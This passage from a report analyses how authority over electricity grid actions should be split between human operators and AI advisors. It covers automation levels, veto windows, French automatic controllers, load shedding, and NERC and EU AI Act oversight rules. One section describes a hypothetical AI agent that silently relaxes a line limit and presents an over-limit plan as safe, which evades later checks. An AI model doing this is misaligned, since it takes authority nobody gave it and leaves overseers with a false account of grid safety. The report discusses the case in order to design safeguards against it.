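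A simulator can show operators ten cases of bad advice in a day. The most useful cases would show when the advisor tends to be wrong, such as after an unrecorded outage or when voltage is unusually low. Operators could then distrust it in those conditions and keep accepting good advice in others. Showing them a string of failures without such a pattern might make them distrust all of its advice.

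The same sessions could measure f and c. If TenneT's eight senior operators each judged 50 good proposals and 10 bad ones, the company would have 400 good cases and 80 bad ones. An f of 5% would produce about 20 wrong refusals and an f of 2% about 8, so the company could roughly tell the two rates apart. With only 80 bad cases, the estimate of c would be uncertain by at least 11 percentage points either way.

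But operators who know that one proposal in six is bad will check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift, so the trial would probably overstate how well the veto works. To get a realistic figure, the company would have to slip bad proposals into routine simulator training at about the rate the advisor produces them, and collect the results over months.

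## Ways of dividing authority between operator and machine

An operator's veto can improve decisions about some kinds of action and worsen decisions about others. A company therefore has to decide, for each kind of action an AI advisor proposes, who may start it, who may stop it, and what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and described ten levels of automation. In simplified wording, they are:

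| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the person |
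| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

The biggest change in authority comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the software acts only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the operator learns afterwards. This matters because an operator who doesn't know that software has just changed a generator's output will plan the next step using outdated information about the grid.

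A single number can't describe most real systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation, and familiar grid equipment shows how far the stages can differ:

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
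|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency analysis | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| GridOptions | Machine | Machine | Shared | Person |
| Circuit breaker that an operator opens from the desk | Shared | Person | Person | Machine |
| Remedial action scheme | Machine | Machine, by comparing a reading with a threshold | Machine, with a fixed response | Machine |

The remedial action scheme has the simplest analysis in the table and the most authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that runs computer services, ranks systems by the strongest action they take without a new human decision, regardless of model size. An AI agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that follows a list, but it still can't change anything. A simple controller that can't diagnose a fault may still be authorized to carry out one approved repair.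 TenneT could likewise give GridOptions a far better search method without ceding any formal authority.

The levels are less useful for predicting how well people will work with a system. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. The levels are safer to use as labels for who may do what.

### Five arrangements

Most proposals for AI in control rooms amount to one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them.

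| Arrangement | Who starts the action | Who can stop it | If nobody answers | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only (levels 2–3) | The operator | The operator | Nothing happens | The operator chooses too late, or the best option isn't on the list |
| One recommendation that needs approval (level 5) | The operator, by approving it | The operator | Nothing happens | The operator approves without checking, or good advice expires unanswered |
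| Action after a veto window (level 6) | Software | The operator, until the window closes | The action goes ahead | The operator is busy, and the software treats silence as consent |
| Pre-authorised action within limits (usually level 7) | Software, when the stated conditions occur | The built-in limits, or an operator who switches the function off | The action goes ahead, up to its limit | The conditions occur in an event nobody planned for, or the permitted action is too small |
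| Full automatic control (levels 7–10) | Software | The operator, by taking over the whole task, if the design allows it | Software stays in control | Software repeats a wrong action quickly, and the person who takes over is unprepared |

Approval and a veto window can look almost the same on a screen, with one proposal and one button. To see how much the default matters, suppose that in a busy hour an operator reviews 70% of proposals before they expire. Of those, they refuse 5% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad.

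| Arrangement | Good actions carried out | Bad actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Needs approval | 66.5% | 42% |
| Veto window | 96.5% | 72% |

Both rows assume the same quality of operator and software, so they differ only in what happens to the 30% of proposals that nobody looked at. If 95% of proposals are good, the veto window carries out 28.5 more good actions and 1.5 more bad ones per 100 proposals. It is therefore better unless a bad action does more than 28.5 / 1.5 = 19 times as much harm as missing a good one. The ratio is well below 19 for trimming a wind farm's output, but it might be higher for switching a line that supplies a city.

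The length of the veto window also matters, because an operator who needs four minutes to check a proposal can't make a reasoned veto in two. If three such proposals arrive together, each with a five-minute window, checking them all takes 12 minutes, so the operator can properly check only one before the windows close. A company that tests a veto window with one proposal at a time will not see this problem, which is most likely to appear during a disturbance.

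### Pre-authorised control in France

France has the clearest working example of pre-authorised action on a transmission grid. RTE's automatic zone controllers, known as NAZA, temporarily reduce wind and solar output when a local grid has more power than its lines can carry.

*New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) divides the work into three layers. Protection devices act in milliseconds. A NAZA controller acts within seconds on an area of about ten substations, following targets from the layer above. The control room works minutes to days ahead, using forecasts and a view of the whole grid.

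The controllers use model predictive control, which requires no machine learning. The software calculates a short series of actions, carries out the first, measures the result and calculates again. Unlike a traditional remedial action scheme, which takes one fixed action, the controllers can act gradually and correct themselves.

*Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes an early design in which RTE left preventive action out of the controller's authority. The controller sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds, but it has no forecast. A separate scheduler runs the N-1 analysis and decides, for example, to empty the battery before an expected surplus so that it has room to charge.

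The French energy regulator, CRE, reports in *Development of a smart electricity grid* (2025) that the number of NAZA controllers rose from 3 at the end of 2022 to 15 at the end of 2024. Another 50 are planned from 2025 to 2028, and CRE wants the faster pace to continue. The main motive is to save money. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026) describes NAZA as a way for local grids to take in more renewable power with less new construction. RTE estimates that planning its grid around occasional cuts in output freed 18 gigawatts of capacity between 2021 and 2024. That avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, while the cuts cost about €15 million a year.

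These savings make automation harder to give up later. A company that cuts output instead of building a new line has to be able to cut output every time the existing lines fill up. If it then switches the controller off, its operators have to manually run a grid with less capacity than it would otherwise have had.

A controller with authority to act also needs equipment that can respond. CRE reports that solar capacity on the low-voltage network of Enedis, France's main distribution company, grew from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024. Most of it cannot be controlled remotely. In some places, the plants that distribution companies can control are no longer enough to relieve congestion, so a controller could correctly take every measure it is permitted to take and still leave a line overloaded.

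### Different roles for different deadlines

TenneT and Delft University of Technology have studied how an operator and an AI advisor should share the slower work. Koster and colleagues held two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was; waiting gives them a better forecast but less time to use it.

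The researchers then used scenario-based design, which means describing in detail how people would work with a future tool before building it. They drew each scenario as a timeline of what the person and the software perceive, decide and do. Each step also has a level of abstraction, from handling a single breaker up to deciding what kind of situation the grid is in. This produced three patterns:

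| | Day-ahead | Intraday | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Operator's main task | Decide which possible situations to prepare for | Weigh cost against risk and build up a plan | Narrow the search and choose |
| Software's main task | Find plans for different forecasts and test each against the others | Improve a partly fixed plan, then keep rechecking it | Find a remedy fast |
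| Result | Families of plans, with no early commitment | A plan in stages | One plan |

In the intraday pattern, the operator might notice that one substation layout appears in most of the good plans. They fix that layout and ask the software for a second change to deal with the remaining overload, then perhaps a third in case the forecast is wrong. The software reruns its studies as new forecasts arrive and alerts the operator if the plan becomes less effective, which GridOptions can't yet do.

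The real-time pattern starts with an unplanned outage. The operator looks at the plans already prepared for it, then asks the software to check them against the next failure as well. The operator carries out seven of the pattern's 11 steps. At 30 seconds each, those seven would take three and a half minutes, in addition to a search that may last up to five minutes. "Real time" here therefore means minutes, and the study doesn't address events that last seconds.

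All three patterns are proposals. The researchers sketched a screen design for them but did not test whether operators using the patterns made better or faster decisions. Such a test matters most for the real-time pattern, because operators would have to set limits on a search when they are busiest.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three modes of human-AI cooperation, which differ in who may act. In "AI-assisted full human control", software may gather and analyse information and make suggestions, but the operator carries out every action. In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act. In full AI-based control, the operator directs a set of automatic functions and ideally never has to intervene in how each one works.

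In joint decision-making, the operator and the software may both respond to the same problem, a risk that the other two modes largely avoid. Making a small cut to wind output twice would waste some energy, and correcting a low voltage twice could push it too high. The operator and the software therefore need to signal their actions to each other, which takes up some of the time that joint decision-making was supposed to save.

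GridOptions uses only the first mode. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would explore the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

### One overload at three deadlines

The right division of authority changes as time runs out. In a hypothetical example, a line carrying wind power from the coast has a continuous limit of 400 megawatts, and a parallel line is out of service for maintenance.

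At 14:00, the forecast shows that the line will carry 440 megawatts at the same time tomorrow. The advisor finds two remedies. Splitting a substation would lower the flow by 60 megawatts at almost no cost. Cutting wind output by 75 megawatts would have the same effect, because each megawatt cut lowers the flow on this line by 0.8 megawatts, but it would waste energy. The operator thinks of a third remedy, which is to ask the maintenance crew to finish early.

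Options only is the right arrangement here. The operator has time to phone the crew, who know things about the parallel line that aren't in the software's data. Leaving the advisor unanswered for an hour does no harm. The crew can't finish early, so the operator chooses the split, which should bring the flow down to 380 megawatts.

At 13:40 the next day the split is in place and the flow is 380 megawatts, as expected. But the wind is stronger than forecast, and the flow is rising by 1 megawatt a minute, so it will reach the limit in 20 minutes. A long list of plans would now slow the operator down, so the advisor recommends one action, cutting wind output by 25 megawatts, which reduces the flow on the line by 20 megawatts. The operator has time to check and approve it.

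The operator might not answer because they are on the phone about something else. Since cutting the wind farms' output is cheap and easy to undo, the company could let the cut go ahead at 13:50 if nobody has answered, which leaves the wind farms ten minutes to respond. If the advisor recommended splitting another substation, the company should wait for the operator's approval, because a mistaken split could overload other lines at once.

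The operator approves the cut, and at 14:00 the flow is 380 megawatts. A new trading period starts at that moment, and large batteries near the coast begin to sell power. The flow rises by 1 megawatt a second, so it will reach the limit in 20 seconds. If the operator takes five seconds to notice the rise, ten to read a proposal and five to click, there is no time left to check the proposal.

This is a case for pre-authorised action. The company could allow a controller to hold back the batteries, and then the wind farms, by up to 100 megawatts in total whenever the flow passes 385 megawatts. The controller would not be allowed to open a line or disconnect a customer. It could send an order every five seconds, which allows about three orders before the flow reaches 400 megawatts.

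The line provides some protection if the controller fails. A line can usually exceed its continuous limit for a short time because its conductors take time to heat up. On this basis, RTE (2018) planned a "curative" mode for its batteries that brings the flow back below the limit within the permitted time after an incident. RTE (2025) counts such temporary overruns every year and found that the 2024 number was in line with the 2017–2023 average. If the relay disconnected the coastal line at exactly 400 megawatts, a company would need much stronger evidence before relying on the controller.

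None of the three deadlines requires full automatic control. Software with that much authority could also have split another substation at 14:00:05, and that decision could have been as wrong as the one the German operators made in 2006.

### Four criteria for ceding authority

The example used four criteria: how much time is available, whether people can undo the action, whether anyone can check the result, and what happens if the arrangement fails. Common remedial actions differ considerably on these criteria.

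| Action | Shortest time available | Can people undo it? | Can anyone check the result? | What if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cut in wind output | Seconds | Yes, within minutes | Yes, after each small step | The line's short-term rating gives some time |
| Splitting a substation | Usually minutes | Usually | By simulation before, by measurement only afterwards | Operators rejoin the substation or change generation |
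| Disconnecting customers | Seconds | Supply returns, but some harm remains | The effect, but not whether it was necessary | Possibly a blackout |

The simplest criterion is time. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) describe an analysis by Inagaki that compared people with automation under short deadlines, such as when an aircraft engine fails just before the plane reaches the speed at which the pilot must commit to taking off. The analysis favours automation whenever the person can't respond effectively in time. That is a good reason to rule out the person, but it doesn't show that a particular machine will do the right thing. Spain's automatic defences in 2025 were fast enough, but they were designed for a different danger.

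Actions can be harder to reverse than they seem. An operator can in principle always close a line again, but in 2011 the Arizona company couldn't because the voltages at the two ends had drifted too far out of phase. Companies should therefore ask whether people could still undo an action under the conditions in which they would want to.

An action that software can take in small steps is easier to check. A measurement after each step shows whether the flow is changing as intended, so an error is limited to a few seconds of action. This is a large part of why a simple controller can safely have authority that a much more sophisticated planning tool should not. Splitting a substation can't be done in small steps, so it has to be checked by simulation, which takes time and depends on the accuracy of the model.

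The criteria can also conflict. Having less time to act strengthens the case for automation but makes a person less useful as the fallback. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want full automation to be able to return to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that a person regains detailed control. When action is needed within seconds, that person would take over too late, so the fallback has to be another machine, such as a relay with its own measurements.

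Staff who serve as the fallback may get worse at taking over as the automation improves. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, would have companies regularly withdraw the agent and measure whether staff can take over within the original time. This is a good proposal because the agent's own performance figures don't measure whether staff have kept their skills.

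Zhang and colleagues choose between arrangements using similar criteria: reaction time, how irreversible an error is, and how much information from different sources the decision needs. They would have the agent advise on day-ahead plans, seek approval at checkpoints when rescheduling during the day, and act alone within limits on work that takes seconds to minutes. They keep AI agents out of protection entirely, because relays have to behave predictably enough for engineers to test them fully.

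There is less agreement about when to give a system more authority. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interviewee supports keeping a human in the loop in the energy industry at first, then taking the human out in steps as confidence grows. Zhang and colleagues object to this and want evidence from rare conditions before each step, because that is when confidence in the system is needed, yet it is gained in normal conditions.

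A small calculation supports the objection. If an advisor makes no mistakes in 300 ordinary cases, its true error rate in them is probably below 1%. If it also makes no mistakes in five severe storms, its error rate in storms could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The company would know very little about how the advisor behaves in a storm, despite its perfect record.

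### Load shedding, where the criteria conflict

Load shedding is the hardest case because it can be extremely urgent and a mistake can do great harm. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which discusses AI in critical infrastructure, accepts more autonomy only if people can monitor a system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and it reserves high-consequence decisions for people. Disconnecting a city district is one of those decisions, but if it has to happen within seconds, no person can decide at the time.

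The arithmetic also leads somewhere uncomfortable. Disconnecting customers is worthwhile when

chance of a blackout without it > harm from disconnecting / harm from a blackout.

In 2003, shedding 1,500 megawatts of load might have prevented the loss of 61,800. If harm depends only on the megawatts lost, and disconnecting customers is sure to work, then disconnecting them does less expected harm than waiting whenever the risk of a blackout is above 1,500 / 61,800, or about 2.4%. A company that followed this rule would disconnect customers at a 3% risk, even though in 97 of every 100 such cases there would have been no blackout anyway.

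Even if that rule minimised the total harm, few operators would want to defend it to the people who lost power unnecessarily. Operators also couldn't learn much from the results, because they can see that the voltage recovered after they disconnected a district, but not whether it would have recovered anyway.

The rule also depends on a reliable estimate of a small risk. An AI advisor that put the risk at 3% when it was 0.3% would disconnect customers far too often, and emergencies are so rare that the mistake could go unnoticed for years. Conventional automatic load shedding doesn't require this estimate because it acts only after frequency or voltage has fallen below a set value. This makes unnecessary disconnections less likely, but more customers may have to lose power because the action comes later.

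A reasonable division is for people to decide beforehand which customers a machine may disconnect, in what order, how many at a time and under which measured conditions. A tested automatic scheme then acts within those limits. Before the scheme has to act, while there are still minutes left, an AI advisor can warn the operator and propose a smaller disconnection that needs approval. This lets people make the moral judgement about whom to cut off while they have time to think.

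### The dispute over operator discretion

PJM takes the position most protective of the operator, whose discretion it calls "more important than ever". In the October 2026 article setting out this position, Khan also wrote that PJM needs better tools to give operators more time and the right data. He listed uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts, checking how well power plants follow instructions, and training operators, none of which requires software to act on the grid.

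This position is sensible for decisions that take minutes or hours. Operators often have information that the software lacks, such as what a maintenance crew can manage, and a tool that gives them more time lets them make better use of it. But Khan's article gives no evidence that discretion improves decisions, and doesn't discuss what should happen when the operator has no time to exercise it. On PJM's grid, as on every large grid, relays and other automatic controls already handle those cases.

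People who want more automatic control cite operators' workload. Zhang and colleagues argue that renewable power forces companies to revise their plans more often, while the number of licensed operators can't grow as fast. If a person must understand and act on every new plan within a 15-minute cycle, that person becomes the bottleneck.

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that an AI agent should handle the whole cycle, from interpreting the goal and collecting information to carrying out the plan and remembering what worked, with people as a checkpoint. "Incomplete agentic is ineffective agentic," they write. Existing tools are evidence against this. Companies use both GridOptions, which stops at a plan, and the French controllers, which neither set their own goals nor negotiate with anyone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the few energy agents that do run the whole cycle have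 done so only on simulators.

Some operators agree that they need more automation. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators said that balancing the grid takes more active work than before and that automation is essential. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because earlier tools had been outdated or too numerous. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but these operators don't seem to be simply defending their jobs against automation.

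Critics of human approval also object that the person's role may exist only in name. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) is about research, but its test applies equally well to a control room. Approval is real only if the person can look at the evidence, ask for further checks, and refuse the proposal or pass it to someone else. Otherwise it risks becoming a formality, and the person may take the blame for a result they couldn't control.

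A company can calculate whether its operators have time to check an AI advisor's proposals before approving them. If the advisor sends 12 proposals an hour and each takes six minutes to check, checking them all would take 72 minutes. Even if the operator does nothing else, at least two of the 12 will expire or go through without a proper check. The company would have to limit the number of proposals, make them easier to check, or stop counting approval as a safeguard.

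*Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" and recalls that early writers on automation distinguished monitoring from control. The phrase can describe an operator who chooses every action or one who watches a screen while software acts. A company that promises to keep a human in the loop should therefore say what that person can stop and how long they have to do it.

The critics are right that an operator's click would have been a formality in the last 20 seconds of the overload example. Their objection is much weaker for decisions made a day ahead. A company could give people a real decision earlier, so removing them wouldn't necessarily make the grid safer. In France, the control room can still set the targets that the controllers follow, even though operators don't approve each five-second order.

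### Influence without formal authority

An advisor can also influence decisions it has no authority to make. Zheng and colleagues distinguish formal authority from effective influence, and note that whoever controls which options and evidence people see can steer the outcome.

In the overload example, the advisor listed a substation split and a cut in wind output. It left out returning the parallel line to service early because it had no data on what the crew could do. The operator happened to think of that option. A less experienced one might have picked the better of the two listed plans and felt fully in charge, and the log would have recorded the decision as a person's free choice.

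Sometimes an AI agent changes the limits a plan must meet as well as the list of plans it offers. Suppose no available plan keeps the coastal line below 400 megawatts. The agent might use a short-term rating of 420 megawatts as the limit, find a plan that reaches 415, and present it as safe. Zhang and colleagues regard this as using authority that nobody gave the agent. It is hard to detect because a later check will also use the new limit, so the plan will pass.

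They propose that people approve in advance which limits an agent may relax, and that a separate safety layer check the problem as well as the answer. For the coastal line, this could be as simple as showing 415 megawatts in red beside the original limit of 400 and asking the operator whether to accept the short-term rating, and for how long.

Operators also need a way to add to the list. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting them enter their own remedial action and compare it with the recommended ones, and having the software alert them when it recommends an action for the first time. The first feature would have let the operator on the coastal grid enter the early return of the parallel line and see its effect before phoning the crew. TenneT could review such entries every month. If operators keep adding the same kind of action, the advisor's list has a gap that affects every shift,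 including those when nobody thinks to look beyond the list.

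## Who is answerable when advice is followed or refused

A system operator company can decide how an AI advisor and a grid operator share authority. After a blackout, however, investigators, regulators and courts will judge whether the operator should have followed or refused the advice, and whether the company should have relied on the advisor at all. Most of the rules they would apply deal with companies and people, because legislators and regulators wrote them before control rooms had AI advisors.

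### Duties for companies, certificates for people

In North America the main rules are NERC's reliability standards, which are mandatory. More than 1,800 organisations have to keep evidence that they comply with them, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024), its reply to the US Department of Energy's questions about AI. Four of the standards bear directly on who may act:

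| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| TOP-001-6 | A company that runs a transmission grid must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by instructing others |
| IRO-001-4 | A reliability coordinator must do the same for its region |
| PER-003-2 | Companies must staff their real-time desks with people who hold a NERC certificate |
| PER-005-2 | Companies must train grid operators for their tasks and verify that they can do them, and verify again within six months if a task changes |

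NERC uses "Transmission Operator" to mean the company that runs a transmission grid, not the person at the desk. The company has the duty to act and faces the penalties for breaking a standard. An older standard, PER-001, required companies to give their operating staff the authority to take real-time action. NERC has retired it, so a company that wants its operators to feel entitled to act should put that authority in writing.

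An AI advisor can't hold a certificate, so it can't fill a post that PER-003-2 reserves for certified people. But the standard doesn't stop software from acting. Remedial action schemes already disconnect generators without an operator's approval, and their owners remain responsible for them. The standards therefore seem to allow any of the five arrangements between operator and machine, as long as certified people fill those posts.

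The training standard could matter more in practice. Judging a remedy that software proposes is a different task from working one out, and a company should check that its operators can do it, including when the advice is bad. However, each company draws up its own list of tasks, so a company that regards the advisor as just another display may not add any new tests.

NERC hopes that AI will let operators with less experience do the work of senior ones, which would help companies that can't find enough skilled staff. This could weaken the human check. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists did much worse than very experienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. If control rooms are at all similar, a junior operator would catch fewer of the advisor's mistakes than the senior operator they replaced, but would still be the certified person who approved them.

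In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The paper is advisory, and companies have to follow only the standards. NERC called its view preliminary, and the evidence for its list of possible uses was thin. In a footnote, NERC cites slides from 2016 and says it also reviewed some AI-generated information.

### Protection for operators who disconnect customers

Load shedding is the action whose consequences an operator has most reason to fear. The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout recommended shielding operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. It also wanted regulators to state publicly that such load shedding does not mean the operator has failed.

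In 2005 the US Congress adopted part of the task force's programme by making reliability standards mandatory, but it did not add a general immunity for load shedding. Protection in the United States still depends largely on state law and on companies' terms of service, which often limit what customers can claim. In 2023, for example, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, in cases that included claims over the 2021 winter storm. ERCOT has this immunity because of the kind of body it is, regardless of whether its control room staff acted in good faith. The immunity does not protect operators from being disciplined by their employer.

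An AI advisor would complicate even the protection that the task force wanted for operators who shed load. An operator who disconnects a district on the software's recommendation would be protected only if the approved guidelines cover that use of the software. An operator who refuses a recommendation to shed load, for good reasons, would have no protection if the grid then collapsed, and the log would be evidence that the software had been right.

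### When European law treats an advisor as high-risk

The European Union has a law specifically about AI, the AI Act, which reserves its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, gives three conditions for AI in infrastructure. A system is high-risk only if it meets all of them:

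- its developer intends it as a safety component;
- the company uses it to manage and operate infrastructure on a list that includes electricity supply;
- the authorities have designated that company a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

The same software could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company and not at a small utility without the designation.

The term "safety component" causes most of the difficulty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed its definition in July 2026 because legislators thought the old one might cover too much. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure may endanger them.

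The same amendments exclude systems that companies use only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation and similar functions. But the next paragraph of the law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, brings a system back in if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a developer can't avoid the rules simply by calling its product an assistant.

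This second route matters because the developer states the intended purpose. TenneT developed GridOptions for its own control room and could therefore describe the tool's purpose as cutting congestion costs. Whether a bad switching plan would endanger anyone depends on the grid, not on that description.

The software's method is unlikely to settle the matter either. GridOptions finds its plans by search and calculation, and the European Union's amended law lists AI types for the bodies that certify systems, including a code for AI "based on search and optimisation".

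### Whether a purely advisory tool is covered

In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of what it would and wouldn't count. Several concern electricity, and the European Commission's help pages give its reasons:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
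| Predicts outages and warns the control centre, where an operator can act | No | It is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It adds to the information behind a decision |
| Forecasts imbalances between generation and demand | No | It has no direct link to harm |

Anomaly detection for a human operator appears in both the high-risk and the non-high-risk examples. The high-risk version supports decisions about critical functions, but an operator who checks an anomaly in live grid data is often making such a decision. A company couldn't tell from these examples alone whether an AI alarm filter is high-risk.

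The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also overlooks missed warnings, which can do much more harm than false alarms, as the silent alarms in Ohio showed. It considers only false alarms when it points out that if the system wrongly predicts an outage, "no outage is created". The Commission also relies on the tool being inessential, which may be true in its first month but not after three years, once operators have stopped looking for the problems it normally finds.

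An advisory tool can be high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, the European Commission has clarified that human involvement doesn't rule out this classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act exempts systems with narrow, supporting roles, but the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a grid has more than a supporting role.

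On this reading, a tool that proposes cheaper switching plans for tomorrow is probably outside the high-risk category, while one that recommends disconnecting customers to prevent a collapse is probably inside it. An advisor that does both should meet the stricter requirements. This reading is uncertain because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) predates the July amendment and isn't binding. It also states that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

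### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Developers have to build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
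- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The wording on automation bias is further evidence that lawmakers expected some purely advisory systems to be high-risk. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

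Article 14's requirements are sensible, but a company could meet them on paper and still have weak oversight. There is little evidence that knowing about automation bias helps people catch bad recommendations. The article also sets no minimum time for a decision. It does require oversight to suit the risks and the context, so a regulator could object to a two-minute veto window for a proposal that takes four minutes to check, though the company would first have to measure how long checking takes.

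No grid company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in electricity supply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, companies' main duty is to support the AI literacy of their staff, and since July 2026 the law has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Many tools may not be covered even in 2027, because the rules apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. GridOptions could be excluded for this reason, whatever its classification. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, but it isn't clear whether a state-owned grid company such as TenneT counts as one.

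The exemption for existing systems gives a company with an advisor from 2026 a reason not to redesign it, even if the redesign would make it safer. The amendment also doesn't define "significant change", so it is unclear whether retraining a model on a new year of data would count.

### The security agencies' guidance

In December 2025 the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It is for companies in any country and creates no legal duties. IPV Security, which sells security services, says the guidance's central message is that AI should improve decisions without replacing human responsibility.

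Few people would object to that principle, but it doesn't settle how much time and information a person needs before it is fair to hold them responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The technology and the organisation behind it then look sound. She named this effect after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

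One of her two main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control room panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them. Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control.

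A later case is even closer to the position of someone supervising an AI system. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch, but people are known to be bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs help.

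Control room operators could likewise be blamed for decisions that an AI advisor shaped. The advisor filters the alarms, chooses which plans to show and takes up most of the time available for the decision. The operator then clicks "approve", and the log records a human decision. If the plan was bad, the company and the software's supplier can both blame the operator, who had the authority to refuse it.

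Grid investigations don't always blame the operator. NERC blamed the 2003 blackout mainly on decisions that organisations had made earlier, and the review of Curaçao's blackout found the operator's change of mode understandable and criticised the procedure and the control logic. Investigators could similarly look beyond an operator's decision to follow or refuse an AI's advice. In the two blackouts, investigators reached their conclusions because they could work out what the operators had seen and how the equipment had behaved. That is harder when the equipment is a model that has since been retrained.

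### The case for keeping someone responsible

The obvious reply to Elish is that people pay more attention to decisions they will have to answer for. If responsibility is spread over an operator, a supplier, a data team and a model, the people involved may each assume that someone else has checked. A named person also gives the public someone to question, and can stop an action when something looks wrong, even if no rule covers it.

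*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than the others.

The result was weaker with professionals. In an earlier study by the same group, telling airline pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking. The study does suggest that writing accountability into a job description won't achieve much by itself.

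Both sides can be right, because an operator's attention helps only when there is something to check and time to check it. An operator who has a day to compare three switching plans, can phone the maintenance crew and can refuse without penalty should answer for the choice. If the operator got one proposal, 20 seconds and a screen fed by the same wrong data as the advisor, the people who approved that arrangement made the real decision and should answer for it instead.

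### How blame changes the next decision

The way a company assigns blame also affects whether its operators follow advice in future. Let q be the operator's own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. Let F be the blame they expect for following bad advice, and R the blame for refusing good advice. An operator who thought only about blame would refuse when

q × F > (1 − q) × R, or q > R / (R + F).

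If following bad advice and refusing good advice bring equal blame, an operator who wants to minimize expected blame refuses when the advice is more likely wrong than right. But if following bad advice brings 2 units of blame, because the supplier shares it, and refusing good advice brings 10, because the operator alone chose to overrule the computer, the operator refuses only when they think the chance that the advice is wrong is above 10/12, or 83%. They would go along with a plan they thought had a 70% chance of being wrong.

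With the numbers reversed, the operator refuses as soon as q passes 17%, and so rejects a lot of good advice. Real operators care about the grid as well as themselves, so the effect would be smaller. But a company that disciplines operators only after refusals, or only after approvals, unintentionally changes how readily they use their veto.

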